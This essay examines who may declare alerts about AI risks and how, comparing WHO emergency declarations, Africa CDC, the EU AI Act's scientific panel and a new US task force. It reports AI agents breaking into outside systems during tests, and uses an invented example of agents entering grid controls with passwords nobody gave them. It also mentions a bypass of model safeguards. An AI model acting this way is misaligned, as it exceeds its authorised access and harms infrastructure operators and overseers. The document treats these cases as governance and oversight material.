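# Who may trigger alerts about AI risks, and by what decision procedures

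## What an AI risk alert is and who takes part in one

An AI risk alert is a formal warning that an artificial intelligence system poses a serious danger. Only a person or body with the right to issue an alert can do so, following a stated procedure. The alert requires, or at least invites, others to act. Other fields have long had such warnings. The World Health Organization (WHO), for instance, can declare a global health emergency. AI has only parts of such a system. Some laws require developers to report accidents, some insiders go to the authorities or the press, and some scientists publish their concerns. Governments, companies and researchers have not agreed on who should have the right to issue an alert, what procedure they should follow, or what to do when the person deciding has a stake in the outcome.

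AI risk alerts mostly concern general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which companies build into many products. The AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, puts extra duties on developers of the most capable models because of "systemic risk", its term for the risk of large-scale harm specific to those models. According to The Brussels Times, this category covers cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, threats to fundamental rights, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear incidents. In the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a UN scientific panel defines loss of control as a situation in which an AI system acts on its own and people have no dependable way to steer, limit or halt it.

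### Five steps, from a log entry to a restriction

In an invented example of how an alert comes about, a company called Halden sells a general-purpose model that electricity networks use for maintenance work. The model runs as an agent, which means that it carries out tasks on its own on a user's behalf. One Monday morning, a Halden engineer reading activity logs sees that several agents have opened control systems at two grid operators in different countries, using passwords that nobody gave them. There have been no power cuts so far.

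She has detected what looks like a danger. Detection depends heavily on a person's role. The grid operators see a valid login, and the regulator sees nothing. The policy institute Chatham House (2026) urges states and companies to prepare for an AI-driven crisis. One of its concerns is that private companies control most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail.

The next step is reporting: the engineer tells Halden's safety team by noon, and the company notifies its national regulator that evening. Halden is now a notifier, a person or body that passes evidence of a risk to those who can assess it. If the company had withheld the logs, the engineer could have gone to the regulator herself. She would then have been both the notifier and a whistleblower, an insider who reports danger or wrongdoing outside the normal chain of command.

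On Tuesday technical experts assess whether the agents stole the passwords or a careless customer left them in a shared file, whether other copies of the model do the same thing, and whether the agents could have cut the power. To find out, they need the logs, access to the model and someone at Halden who will take their calls. They then judge what happened and how bad it could get, but this judgement is still not an alert.

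It becomes an alert on Wednesday, when a declarer (the person or body whose decision turns evidence into a formal alert) decides that the danger warrants it. The declarer might be an official who decides alone after reading the experts' advice, or a panel that votes. A written rule might leave the declarer little to decide. Such a rule contains a trigger, a condition that requires or permits a report or an alert once it is met. In Halden's case, the trigger could be "unauthorised access to critical infrastructure in more than one country". The alert names the model, describes how the agents got in and includes a request for every operator that uses them to change its passwords.

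The responder takes the last step. It is the body that can act on an alert, for example by demanding information or restricting a model. In this example, the regulator orders Halden to cut its agents off from outside networks until it finds the fault. Chatham House recommends that governments prepare such powers in advance, including rapid requests for data, temporary limits on operation and the activation of international channels. Many governments would have few people to use these powers. According to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, a UN official said at a UN summit in Barbados in November 2026 that high-income countries have about 500 incident-response teams and low-income countries have six.

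One body can hold several roles, and much of the disagreement about alerts is over which roles can safely be combined. Under the AI Act, a scientific panel of 60 independent experts can declare an alert, and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, responds. At the WHO, the Director-General declares an emergency with advice from outside experts.

A response can also come before an alert. In May 2017 WannaCry, a malicious program that locked users' files and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. According to Chatham House, some hospital trusts in Britain's National Health Service shut down their own systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them early enough. They had detected the problem, but without an alert they had to improvise a response, not knowing how far the danger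 extended or whether shutting everything down would help.

### Reports, forecasts and assessments

Halden's notice on Monday evening was an incident report, a notice that a harmful or dangerous event has already occurred. The law often requires the developer to file one. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that the AI Act obliges developers of models with systemic risk to document serious incidents and notify the authorities. An incident report gives the authorities material to assess. Filing one does not imply that other people are in danger now, and many reports will concern faults that the developer has already fixed.

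An alert may also be due before any incident has occurred. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* summarises a November 2026 paper by Federico Fusco, who works at Alfaisal University. In his view, a model that is capable enough alters the danger as soon as its developer releases it, even if nobody has yet committed a crime with it. He proposes that developers notify a regulator in confidence at that point.

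A forecast is a claim about what may happen, sometimes with a probability attached. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* reports that an employee of a leading AI company speculated that swarms of agents could take hospital systems offline. The employee was speaking at The Curve, a gathering of AI researchers and commentators in the San Francisco Bay Area in October 2026. However much the speaker knows, nobody who heard the remark has a duty to act on it. A forecast can be sound without calling for an alert. A one-in-twenty chance of an AI-caused blackout within five years is a reason to plan, but it doesn't call for an immediate response like the password change that Halden's logs justify.

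Scientific assessments are easier to mistake for alerts, because experts issue them formally and they can be frightening. In September 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, published a brief on a break-in by AI agents that the company OpenAI was testing. The panel found that stopping those agents did not guarantee that humans could keep control of more capable ones. Newspapers and news agencies reported this as a warning, which it was in the everyday sense, but the panel did not predict that severe loss of control would follow. Its reports are by design "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", in the United Nations' words, and no government had to respond to the brief or restrict a model because of it.

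### False alarms and missed alarms

A declarer can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is an alert about a danger that was not real. For example, the agents may have had permission to use the passwords, in which case two grid operators spent a night overhauling their access systems unnecessarily. A missed alarm is a real danger for which no timely alert came. If the power fails on Thursday and an accurate alert follows on Friday, the alarm still counts as missed.

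It is hard to reduce false alarms and missed alarms at once, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a declarer receives 100 reports like Halden's in a year, and 10 of them describe a real danger. Under a strict rule, the declarer issues an alert only after independent experts have reproduced the behaviour. If that leads to alerts for 5 of the real dangers and 2 harmless glitches, there are 2 false alarms and 5 missed ones. Under a looser rule, any credible report of unauthorised access is enough. If the declarer then issues alerts for 9 real dangers and 30 glitches, there are 30 false alarms and one missed one. The looser rule leads to more alerts of both kinds because glitches and dangers look much alike when the declarer has to decide. Better evidence would separate them and reduce both errors, but gathering it takes time, and the delay can turn a real danger into a missed alarm.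 False alarms also do indirect harm, because operators will be slower to act on the next alert if 30 of a year's 39 turn out to be wrong.

People who write about AI emergencies disagree about whether to fear missed alarms or false alarms more. The UN panel leans towards fearing missed alarms. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel said on releasing the report in July 2026 that policymakers need scientific evidence but may get clear evidence only after the chance to use it has passed. Global Biz Outlook's *The World Is Not Ready for an AI Emergency* similarly defines an AI emergency to include events in which people only suspect that AI is involved, arguing that waiting for forensic certainty in the first hours could be catastrophic. The Cato Institute worries about false alarms. It wants objective, verifiable findings before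 a US governor may claim emergency powers over AI, and it would not accept public anxiety, or a company's internal warning that no outsider has checked, as enough on its own.

The two sides are partly talking about different steps. The essay is about recognising an emergency, while the Cato Institute has in mind state laws under which a declaration immediately lets a governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer property. A false alarm does far more harm under such laws than under a system where an alert only leads others to investigate more closely. One way to ease the trade-off is therefore to require less evidence for an alert than for a restriction.

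In June 2026, after a report that someone had found a way around the safeguards on two models of the developer Anthropic, the US government directed the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to them. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. Biometric Update notes that the episode raised questions about the evidence behind the directive and how anyone could review it. Those questions are not enough to class the episode as a false alarm, but a false alarm with the same consequences would also have left every user without access to the models for 18 days.

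### Why the question became practical in 2026

By the end of August 2026, there were AI dangers of the kind that an alert is for, and at least one responder had legal powers. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Anthropic soon disclosed that its models had hacked into three other organisations, also during testing. On 2 August, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission can fine these developers or cut off their access to the EU market. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

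At the international level, no body appears to have the power to declare an AI emergency as of late November 2026. In *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, Jon Truby asks who decides that an AI incident has become an international emergency, and he suggests the WHO's power over health emergencies as a model. He thinks governments already have the legal tools and need only agree when to use them. After the UN Security Council discussed AI risks in September, IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* described the question of who is in charge if something goes wrong as still unanswered. The same month, 22 countries adopted a declaration on human control of AI. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the declaration and noted a call to explore an international institution that could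 convene states when AI crosses set capability thresholds. In Barbados on 23 November, he asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). These proposals suggest that no body has the power yet, but they don't prove it.

National arrangements are also incomplete. Chinese authorities are extending the country's four-phase emergency framework (prevent, warn, respond and recover) to advanced AI, but *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes the concrete mechanisms for prevention and warning as still under development. In the United States, California and Congress produced three proposals in one week of November 2026 to allow emergency shutdowns of AI systems. None is law yet, and in *Emergency AI Powers Need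 Clear, Testable Triggers*, Bureau of AI doubts that anyone knows what evidence would trigger a shutdown or who would have the authority to order one.

### Five answers to "who decides?"

With so little settled, there are five main answers on offer:

1. One official decides after hearing expert advice, because a single person can act the same day and answer for the decision afterwards.
2. A panel of independent experts decides by vote, so that no one person's misjudgement or loyalties can settle the matter.
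3. A written threshold decides: once the stated condition holds, the report or alert must follow, even if the people involved would rather wait.
4. Anyone with evidence may raise the alarm, since the engineer reading the logs knows about the danger before any official does.
5. A dedicated alert body decides, with its own staff and its own access to AI companies, and does nothing else.

Supporters of the different arrangements disagree on three questions. The first is which arrangement is fast enough and which is least often wrong. The second is what should happen when a notifier or declarer has a conflict of interest, meaning a tie or incentive that could sway, or seem to sway, their judgement. Halden's head of safety would have one if they owned shares in Halden. The third is whether the people who can raise an alert learn enough in time, and whether anyone must act once they have raised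 it.

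## The case for one official who decides on expert advice

One official can read the experts' advice at noon and issue an alert the same evening. A committee first has to find a date when its members are free, give them papers to read and agree on wording that most of them can accept. People who favour leaving the decision to one official also like that everyone knows afterwards who made it. An official who got it wrong can't blame the majority, as a panel member who voted with it could.

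Supporters of this arrangement also argue that experts should assess the danger, and someone with a wider brief should decide what to do about it. Epidemiologists can estimate how fast a virus is spreading, but nobody asks them whether neighbouring countries will respond to an alert by closing their borders, or whether an offended government will stop sharing data. Either reaction could determine whether the alert does any good.

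The WHO's Director-General is the best-known example, and Jon Truby suggests copying this official's power for AI. That power comes from the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country. Since a rewrite in 2005, the regulations have allowed the Director-General to declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). Directors-General have done so at least nine times since 2009, for diseases including influenza, polio, Zika, COVID-19 and Ebola.

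### How the Director-General declares an emergency

A PHEIC is an "extraordinary event" that poses a health risk to other countries through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The definition contains no minimum number of cases or deaths, so it leaves a lot to judgement.

Notifications usually come from governments. When a government's health authorities learn of an unusual outbreak, they assess it with a decision chart in the regulations, which also names some diseases they must always report. If the outbreak could amount to a PHEIC, they must notify the WHO within 24 hours of that assessment. The WHO can also receive reports from other sources and ask the government to verify them, and the government must then send a first reply within 24 hours.

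Under Article 12, a Director-General who believes that a PHEIC is under way must consult the country where it is happening. If the country agrees, the Director-General asks the Emergency Committee, a group of outside experts, for its views on "temporary recommendations" to governments, such as tracing contacts or screening travellers. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the Director-General also asks the committee whether there is an emergency, so the country's government can delay an alert but can't veto it.

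Article 48 gives the Director-General a good deal of control over the committee, which offers its views only when the Director-General requests them. The Director-General picks the members from a standing roster, and at least one should be an expert nominated by the affected country. Article 49 lets that country present its case to the committee, but the country may not ask for a postponement to do so. The committee elects its own chair and writes a short report of each meeting.

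The Emergency Committee's views then go to the Director-General, who makes the final decision. The regulations contain no voting rule for this committee, although they do have one for the Review Committee, a separate group that advises on how the regulations are working and decides by a majority of members present and voting.

Article 12 also lists what the Director-General must consider:

- information from the affected country
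- the decision chart
- the Emergency Committee's advice
- scientific principles, the available evidence and "other relevant information"
- the risks to human health, of international spread and of interference with international traffic

This list only partly supports the idea that the official is there to weigh what the experts cannot. It includes disruption to travel and trade, but not the affected country's economy or the WHO's relations with that country's government, unless these count as "other relevant information". The committee's role is also broader than science, since under Article 48 it advises on the whole question of whether an event is a PHEIC.

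The regulations are less clear about whether the committee must meet before the declaration. Its advice is one of the things the Director-General is to consider, but when the affected country agrees there is an emergency, Article 12 requires the Director-General to consult the committee only about the recommendations. For years this made no practical difference, because Directors-General always convened the committee first.

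That changed in May 2026 with an outbreak of Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and Uganda, caused by the Bundibugyo virus, which had no approved vaccine or specific treatment. According to TimesLIVE's *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in DRC, Uganda health emergency of international concern* (2026), health authorities had reported 8 confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in the DRC's Ituri province by 16 May. Laboratories had also confirmed two cases in Uganda's capital, Kampala, within 24 hours of each other. By 17 May, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the Director-General, had declared a PHEIC and said he would convene the committee urgently.

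Two days later he had to explain himself to the WHO's member states at their annual assembly in Geneva. allAfrica's *DRC-Uganda Ebola Emergency Followed IHR Procedures* quotes him as saying that this was the first time a Director-General had declared a PHEIC before convening the committee. He said he had acted under Article 12, after consulting both countries' health ministers, because of the scale and speed of the epidemic. The committee was due to meet that day to discuss recommendations.

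The episode is good evidence for the claims about speed and accountability. In the DRC's previous major Ebola epidemic, by contrast, the declaration came after the committee's fourth meeting, almost a year into the outbreak (allAfrica, *Ebola Outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo*, 2019). The Director-General had the power to declare both times, but waited for the committee only in the earlier epidemic.

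### What a declaration does, and how it ends

Temporary recommendations are "non-binding advice" under the regulations, so governments can do less than the WHO recommends. They can also do more, within limits. A government that goes further and holds up travellers or goods for more than 24 hours must give the WHO its public health reasons, and the WHO may ask it to reconsider.

Declaring a PHEIC has some legal effects of its own. Before a declaration, the WHO generally may not share widely with other countries what a government has told it about an outbreak, with exceptions such as confirmed international spread. A declaration lifts that restriction and obliges the WHO to help countries get fair access to vaccines, medicines and other health products.

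The recommendations lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them. That forces everyone to look at the evidence again. In the 2026 Ebola epidemic, the WHO published new recommendations in August and November, both times after a committee meeting. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), which reproduces the latest amendments to the regulations, also includes a rule that temporary recommendations may not continue beyond the second annual assembly after the declaration.

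The declaration has no expiry date. It ends when the Director-General consults the affected country, goes back to the committee, and concludes that the event no longer fits the definition. The affected country can propose ending it and argue its case before the committee.

### The "pandemic emergency" tier

In June 2024, after the COVID-19 pandemic and two years of negotiations, the WHO's member states added a higher level of alert. A "pandemic emergency" is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions:

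1. It has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
2. It is exceeding the capacity of health systems in those countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
3. It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
4. It needs rapid, fair and better-coordinated international action involving the whole of government and society.

The Director-General declares a pandemic emergency by the same procedure as a PHEIC. After deciding that an event is a PHEIC, the Director-General must decide whether it is also a pandemic emergency. The new label adds few legal duties, since the WHO's obligations on access to health products apply to any PHEIC. Its main use is to warn governments that an event is worse than other PHEICs.

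The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025, except in the eleven countries that had rejected them, which included the United States, Argentina, Canada, Germany, Israel and Italy. Seven of the eleven did so because their parliaments first had to approve new international obligations, and they planned to withdraw their rejections after that. The US rejection looks more political. If a Director-General declares a pandemic emergency, countries that still reject the amendments will not have accepted that this level of alert exists. The Director-General applied the criteria for a pandemic emergency to the Ebola outbreak of May 2026 and found that it did not meet them.

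### Mpox in July 2022: the official goes against most of the experts

Mpox is a viral disease related to smallpox that spreads mainly through close contact. It had circulated in parts of Africa for decades before it began to spread in Europe and the Americas in the spring of 2022. In June the Emergency Committee advised Tedros that the outbreak was not a PHEIC, and he accepted that advice. By the time the committee met again on 21 July, countries had reported roughly 16,000 cases and five deaths.

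This time the members could not agree. News reports put the split at nine against a declaration and six in favour, but these were opinions rather than formal votes, and the WHO's own account recorded only a lack of consensus. Opponents noted that the disease was rarely severe and that most cases were among men who have sex with men, and they feared that an alert would increase stigma. Supporters thought that the outbreak met the definition and expected more waves of infection.

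Tedros declared a PHEIC on 23 July and explained the decision by going through the considerations in Article 12. The virus had spread quickly to countries that had not seen it before, the criteria for an emergency were met, the committee was divided, and many scientific questions remained open. He assessed the risk as moderate worldwide and high in Europe.

If the nine-to-six split is right, a panel deciding by simple majority would have issued no alert that day. To supporters of a single official, the procedure worked as it should, because the experts could not agree and the official decided within two days and gave reasons. But the case doesn't fit their account of which considerations the experts and the official should each weigh. Some of the experts worried about stigma, a social consequence of the alert, while the official stayed close to the legal definition.

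Later events did not settle who was right. By the time Tedros ended the emergency in May 2023, countries had reported more than 87,000 cases and about 140 deaths. The case count supports the members who expected the disease to keep spreading, and the low number of deaths supports those who thought it mild. New cases began to fall within weeks of the declaration, but vaccination and changes in behaviour were already under way, so it is hard to credit the alert with much of the decline.

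The disagreement was also unusual. Roojin Habibi, a scholar of global health law, counts one occasion in more than fifteen years under the current regulations when a Director-General departed from the committee's recommendations. An official who nearly always follows the experts usually acts no faster than they do. The power to overrule them therefore matters in few cases, but those are the cases where the experts are divided and an alert is likely to be most controversial.

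### August 2024: two alerts in two days

Two years later, mpox was spreading across more than a dozen African countries. On 13 August 2024 the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's public health agency, declared a "public health emergency of continental security". The WHO declared a PHEIC the next day.

Africa CDC had acquired this power in 2022, and its procedure resembles the WHO's. A 20-member expert group advised the agency's head, Jean Kaseya, the day before he announced the decision. But the rules were much less detailed than the WHO's. The agency's statute allows it to declare a continental emergency in close consultation with the affected countries, but does not define one or name the person who decides. The expert group therefore wrote its own definition and criteria, though the next group could write different ones. The criteria cover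 nine areas, including severity, transmission, pressure on health systems and public fear.

Global Strategy Lab's *Who Has the Power to Declare a Global Health Emergency?* (2026) introduces an essay in which Habibi, the organisation's research director for global health law, examines what happens when several bodies can declare an emergency. She sees good reasons for a separate African alert. In her account, the WHO has tended to act decisively once an outbreak threatens rich countries, and the worst example was its delay over Ebola in West Africa in 2014. A continental alert lets African governments declare a disease urgent without waiting for the WHO to agree. She also thinks Africa CDC's announcement may have forced the WHO to act.

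That last point is hard to establish, because Tedros had announced about a week earlier that he would convene the Emergency Committee, and a PHEIC might well have followed on 14 August anyway. Still, a rival makes it harder for an official to put off acting on the evidence, whether or not it changed the outcome in this case.

Habibi is equally concerned that governments may not know which alert to follow, or what each one requires of them. Neither Africa CDC nor the WHO has the money or staff to deliver vaccines and treatments quickly without outside help, and a second declaration doesn't provide more of either. A WHO committee on which she had earlier served reviewed proposals for regional alerts and warned that they could duplicate or fragment systems already under strain. In September 2024 Africa CDC and the WHO dealt with part of the problem by agreeing on a joint plan with a single budget.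 The plan shows that rivals can cooperate on the response, but because it came after both had declared emergencies, it doesn't show that they will agree on when to declare one. The same question arises in Europe, because the European Union has had its own power to declare a health emergency since 2022.

### Politics, blunt alerts and reliance on one person

Critics object that a single official is easy to pressure. The WHO's Director-General depends on governments for information, money and the job, and has to consult the affected government before declaring an emergency. The expert committee offers only limited protection because it meets in private and the WHO publishes only part of its reasoning. Habibi notes a widespread concern that the WHO applies the legal criteria inconsistently as a result.

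Supporters can answer that politics will affect the decision whoever makes it. Affected countries have good reason to fear a PHEIC, because other governments often respond with trade and travel bans that the WHO has not recommended. When the committee finally recommended a PHEIC for Ebola in 2019, its chair, Robert Steffen, warned governments not to use it as an excuse for such restrictions. Someone has to judge whether an alert will bring help or punishment, and it should be a named official who has to defend the decision in public. This reply is convincing only if the official gives full reasons. The regulations require the Director-General to send governments the committee's views and the evidence behind any recommendations. That is more openness than many national warning systems offer, but the regulations do not require a public account of the pressures on the decision.

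A second complaint is that, for most of the PHEIC's history, WHO could either declare a global emergency or issue no formal alert. An official who is 40% sure has no suitable warning to give. The 2024 amendments don't help with this, because they added a higher level of alert, not a lower one. Governments rejected a proposal for an "early action alert", which would have covered events that fall short of a PHEIC but still call for WHO advice.

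The WHO has found other ways to grade its warnings. It classed the 2018–19 Ebola outbreak internally as a level 3 emergency, its most serious grade, long before it declared a PHEIC. It can also vary the advice that comes with an alert. In August 2026, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), the Director-General issued separate Ebola recommendations to different groups of countries, based on the risk each group faced. Varying the advice in this way, even when the alert itself is all or nothing, deals with most of the complaint about excessive responses. But it doesn't provide a lower level of alert, which an official needs when the evidence is uncertain.

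The most serious weakness is that the decision depends on one person. The Emergency Committee cannot meet on its own initiative, and Articles 12, 48 and 49 do not allow it to declare an emergency against the Director-General's wishes. The Director-General also picks the experts who might point out a mistake in his or her judgment. A cautious, distracted or compromised Director-General could therefore single-handedly cause a missed alarm.

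Part of the answer is that others besides the Director-General can speak. Governments can publish what they know, and Africa CDC has shown that a regional body can declare an emergency first. But this defence of a single official relies on adding a second one, which brings back the confusion that worries Habibi. That confusion seems worth accepting where a missed alarm would be catastrophic, provided that the two declarers agree beforehand on what each alert means.

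Declaring an emergency quickly does not guarantee that the outbreak will be contained. By mid-November 2026, WHO (2026) had counted more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths in the Ebola epidemic that Tedros had declared an emergency before his committee met. Uganda brought its part of the outbreak under control, and WHO reported in August that the country had detected no new cases since 16 July, while the epidemic in the DRC kept growing. Because the same alert covered both countries, the difference must lie in what happened within each, and Tedros had pointed in May to the armed conflict in Ituri.

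### Which officials could issue an AI alert today?

The WHO's Director-General could issue an alert about AI in a narrow set of cases. The International Health Regulations define disease as an illness or medical condition "irrespective of origin or source", so the Director-General could declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) over an outbreak of a virus designed with an AI model, but not over a model that broke into power grids.

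The UN Secretary-General has a broader power under Article 99 of the UN Charter. He may bring to the Security Council's attention any matter that in his opinion may threaten international peace and security. He can do this without a committee, and a serious AI incident could qualify. This power falls short of declaring an emergency, since the Council doesn't have to act. There is also no set procedure that gives him technical advice or requires AI companies to send him evidence.

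At the national level, the obvious candidate is Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies. On 4 October 2026 President Trump put him in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence). The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* noted that Trump had not said what powers the force would have, and El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found no indication of its authority in the announcement.

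Later accounts describe a task force that studies, coordinates and recommends. According to Trump's post, reproduced in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), it will coordinate the federal government's efforts to keep America ahead in AI and to protect Americans' interests. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new* (2026) reports that it will also handle the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure and others, including consumers and religious organisations. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. It reports to the president and his chief of staff.

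The public knows of the group's charter only through press reports. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, which relies on The Wall Street Journal's account, the charter has the group review how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other AI incidents, then recommend ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities", which means making better use of powers that other agencies already have. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds that the group will consider whether AI companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around their models' safeguards. The group has 120 days to report, which would be 1 February 2027 if the clock started with the announcement.

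According to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), the group adopted its charter at its first meeting, in mid-October, and asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to study three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of AI models. Clayton said afterwards that the group had set out a path for implementing the White House accord on AI safety, which six technology companies had signed in September. The accord calls for outside reviews and risk assessments, but signing it was voluntary and it appears to have no legal force. Clayton can ask the companies to keep their promises, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that he can force them to.

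None of these accounts mentions a power to declare an AI emergency, demand information from a developer or restrict a model. Clayton could still warn the president or the public as Director of National Intelligence, and the agencies in the group keep their own legal powers. The Justice Department has since created a separate task force, which National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes as a way to coordinate investigations and prosecutions involving AI. The task force is the department's main point of contact with Clayton's group, but its listed tasks don't include issuing warnings.

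More could change in February. Democrats in Congress have called the group a poor substitute for enforceable safeguards, and Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that it lacks a durable strategy authorised by Congress. New legal powers over AI companies look unlikely for now because Trump has ruled out federal regulation.

If Congress nevertheless gave Clayton a power modelled on Article 12, he would have two public tasks that could conflict. He has said that "the risk of not being first is high", and an alert about a leading American model could slow down the company he is supposed to keep in front. The WHO's Director-General faces a milder version of this problem. The regulations require protection against disease while avoiding unnecessary interference with travel and trade, but the Director-General is not expected to promote the subject of an alert.

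The WHO's timetable would also need to change. In the invented Halden case, the company reported its agents' break-in on Monday evening. A 48-hour consultation with Halden's home government could have run until Wednesday evening, with the agents still connected to outside networks. It would be easy enough to write a limit of a few hours into law, but harder to make sure that the official heard about the break-in on Monday. Governments must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing a possible emergency, but the group that Clayton leads is still considering whether American AI companies should have any such duty to the government.

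## The case for a panel that decides by vote

If Jay Clayton alone could issue an AI alert, a president who wanted to stop one would have to persuade only him. If a panel of 60 experts decided by majority vote, the president would have to change 30 members' minds to stop an alert that all 60 supported. He would need fewer if the panel were already divided, but everyone he approached could tell the press.

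Supporters of voting panels also argue that no one person knows enough to judge an AI incident. In the Halden example, it might take one specialist to trace the passwords, another to judge whether the agents could have cut the power, and a third to predict whether the company's next model will behave the same way. An official deciding alone can ask experts, but has to choose whom to believe if they disagree. On a panel, the experts can challenge each other before they vote.

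A joint warning is also harder to dismiss as one person's opinion. In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, said AI developers believed the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* (2026), a reporter raised his remarks at a UN event later that month, and several experts there objected to the tone of such warnings. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, said the problem with shouting is that "someone else can also shout very loudly".

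The same day, the UN panel released a different kind of warning, a brief on the Hugging Face break-in. According to the United Nations, the brief separated what the break-in had shown from what might happen with more capable agents. The panel's members include an executive at Google DeepMind, so it would be hard to dismiss the brief as the work of people who dislike AI companies. But a joint text will usually make more cautious claims than its most worried signatory would have made alone.

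### How the EU's scientific panel issues an alert

The EU's AI Act gives its scientific panel the right to send the AI Office a "qualified alert", which is a reasoned warning about a general-purpose AI model. The panel can do so on either of the two grounds in the European Commission's *Article 90*:

1. It has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level".
2. It has reason to suspect that a model meets the conditions in Article 51 of the Act, which define a model with systemic risk.

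The second ground is that a model meets the conditions in Article 51, even if it has caused no incident and poses no specific danger. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the article covers models with "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has these if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission can also designate a model that has equivalent capabilities or impact. The panel could therefore issue an alert about a developer that had trained a very large model without accepting the extra duties that come with it.

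"Reason to suspect" is a low standard of evidence, well below the verified findings that the Cato Institute wants before a governor can claim emergency powers. This low standard suits an alert whose purpose, according to the European Commission's *Recital 163*, is to trigger follow-ups such as investigations.

The detailed procedure is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). Members of the panel can start preparing an alert at any time on their own initiative, so they don't have to wait for the Commission to ask. After that, the number of members who have to agree rises with the seriousness of the step:

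| Step | Rule | Members needed out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare an alert | Members' own initiative | No minimum |
| Ask the chair for a hearing | Three members | 3 |
| Ask the Commission to demand information from a developer | One third of members | 20 |
| Issue a qualified alert | Simple majority of members | 31 |

At a hearing, the panel gathers evidence from outsiders such as companies and researchers. The chair doesn't have to agree to hold one. If a hearing goes ahead, the Commission must publish its conclusions and a list of participants.

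The rules for requesting information are stricter. Only a rapporteur, a panel member whom the Commission's staff have appointed to lead a task, can make a request. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request covers no more than the task requires. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking account of the developer's trade secrets. It can refuse, but must tell the panel why.

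Members who start work on an alert on their own initiative may be unable to request a developer's records. The Commission may appoint a rapporteur for each task but does not have to, and without one, 20 signatures are not enough to make the request. There is no evidence that the Commission would withhold an appointment to prevent a request, but without the records, members would have to rely on published research and whatever people choose to tell them.

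The alert must include a contact at the company, the facts, and the panel's reasons. Members can add anything else they consider relevant, including information they gathered themselves.

The regulation requires the panel to vote by a simple majority of its members, which on its plain wording means more than half of all 60, whether or not they take part. An absence therefore has the same effect as a vote against. If 15 members are travelling or fail to reply, 31 of the remaining 45 have to agree, which is more than two-thirds. The panel could reduce this problem by adopting a "silence procedure" in its rules of procedure, which the regulation allows. Members would then count as agreeing unless they objected by a deadline.

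### What the AI Office does with an alert

The AI Office has two weeks to deal with an alert once the alert is complete. At any point before deciding, it can ask for more information, and the alert then counts as incomplete until the panel supplies the information. For example, if the panel sends a complete alert on 1 March, the AI Office has until 15 March. If it asks for more evidence on 14 March and the panel takes ten days to supply it, the alert is complete on 24 March and the new deadline is 7 April. The regulation doesn't limit how often the AI Office can do this.

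At the end of that period, the AI Office has to choose between acting and closing the alert. If it acts, it can use three articles of the AI Act:

- Article 91 allows requests for documents and information from the developer.
- Article 92 allows evaluations of the model itself, which the Commission may ask members of the panel to carry out.
- Article 93 allows the Commission to request measures from the developer.

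An alert can also lead the Commission to classify a model as posing systemic risk. The developer must then assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. Before launching any measures, the AI Office must inform the AI Board, where the member states have representatives. A rapporteur and two other panel members then advise the Commission on what to do.

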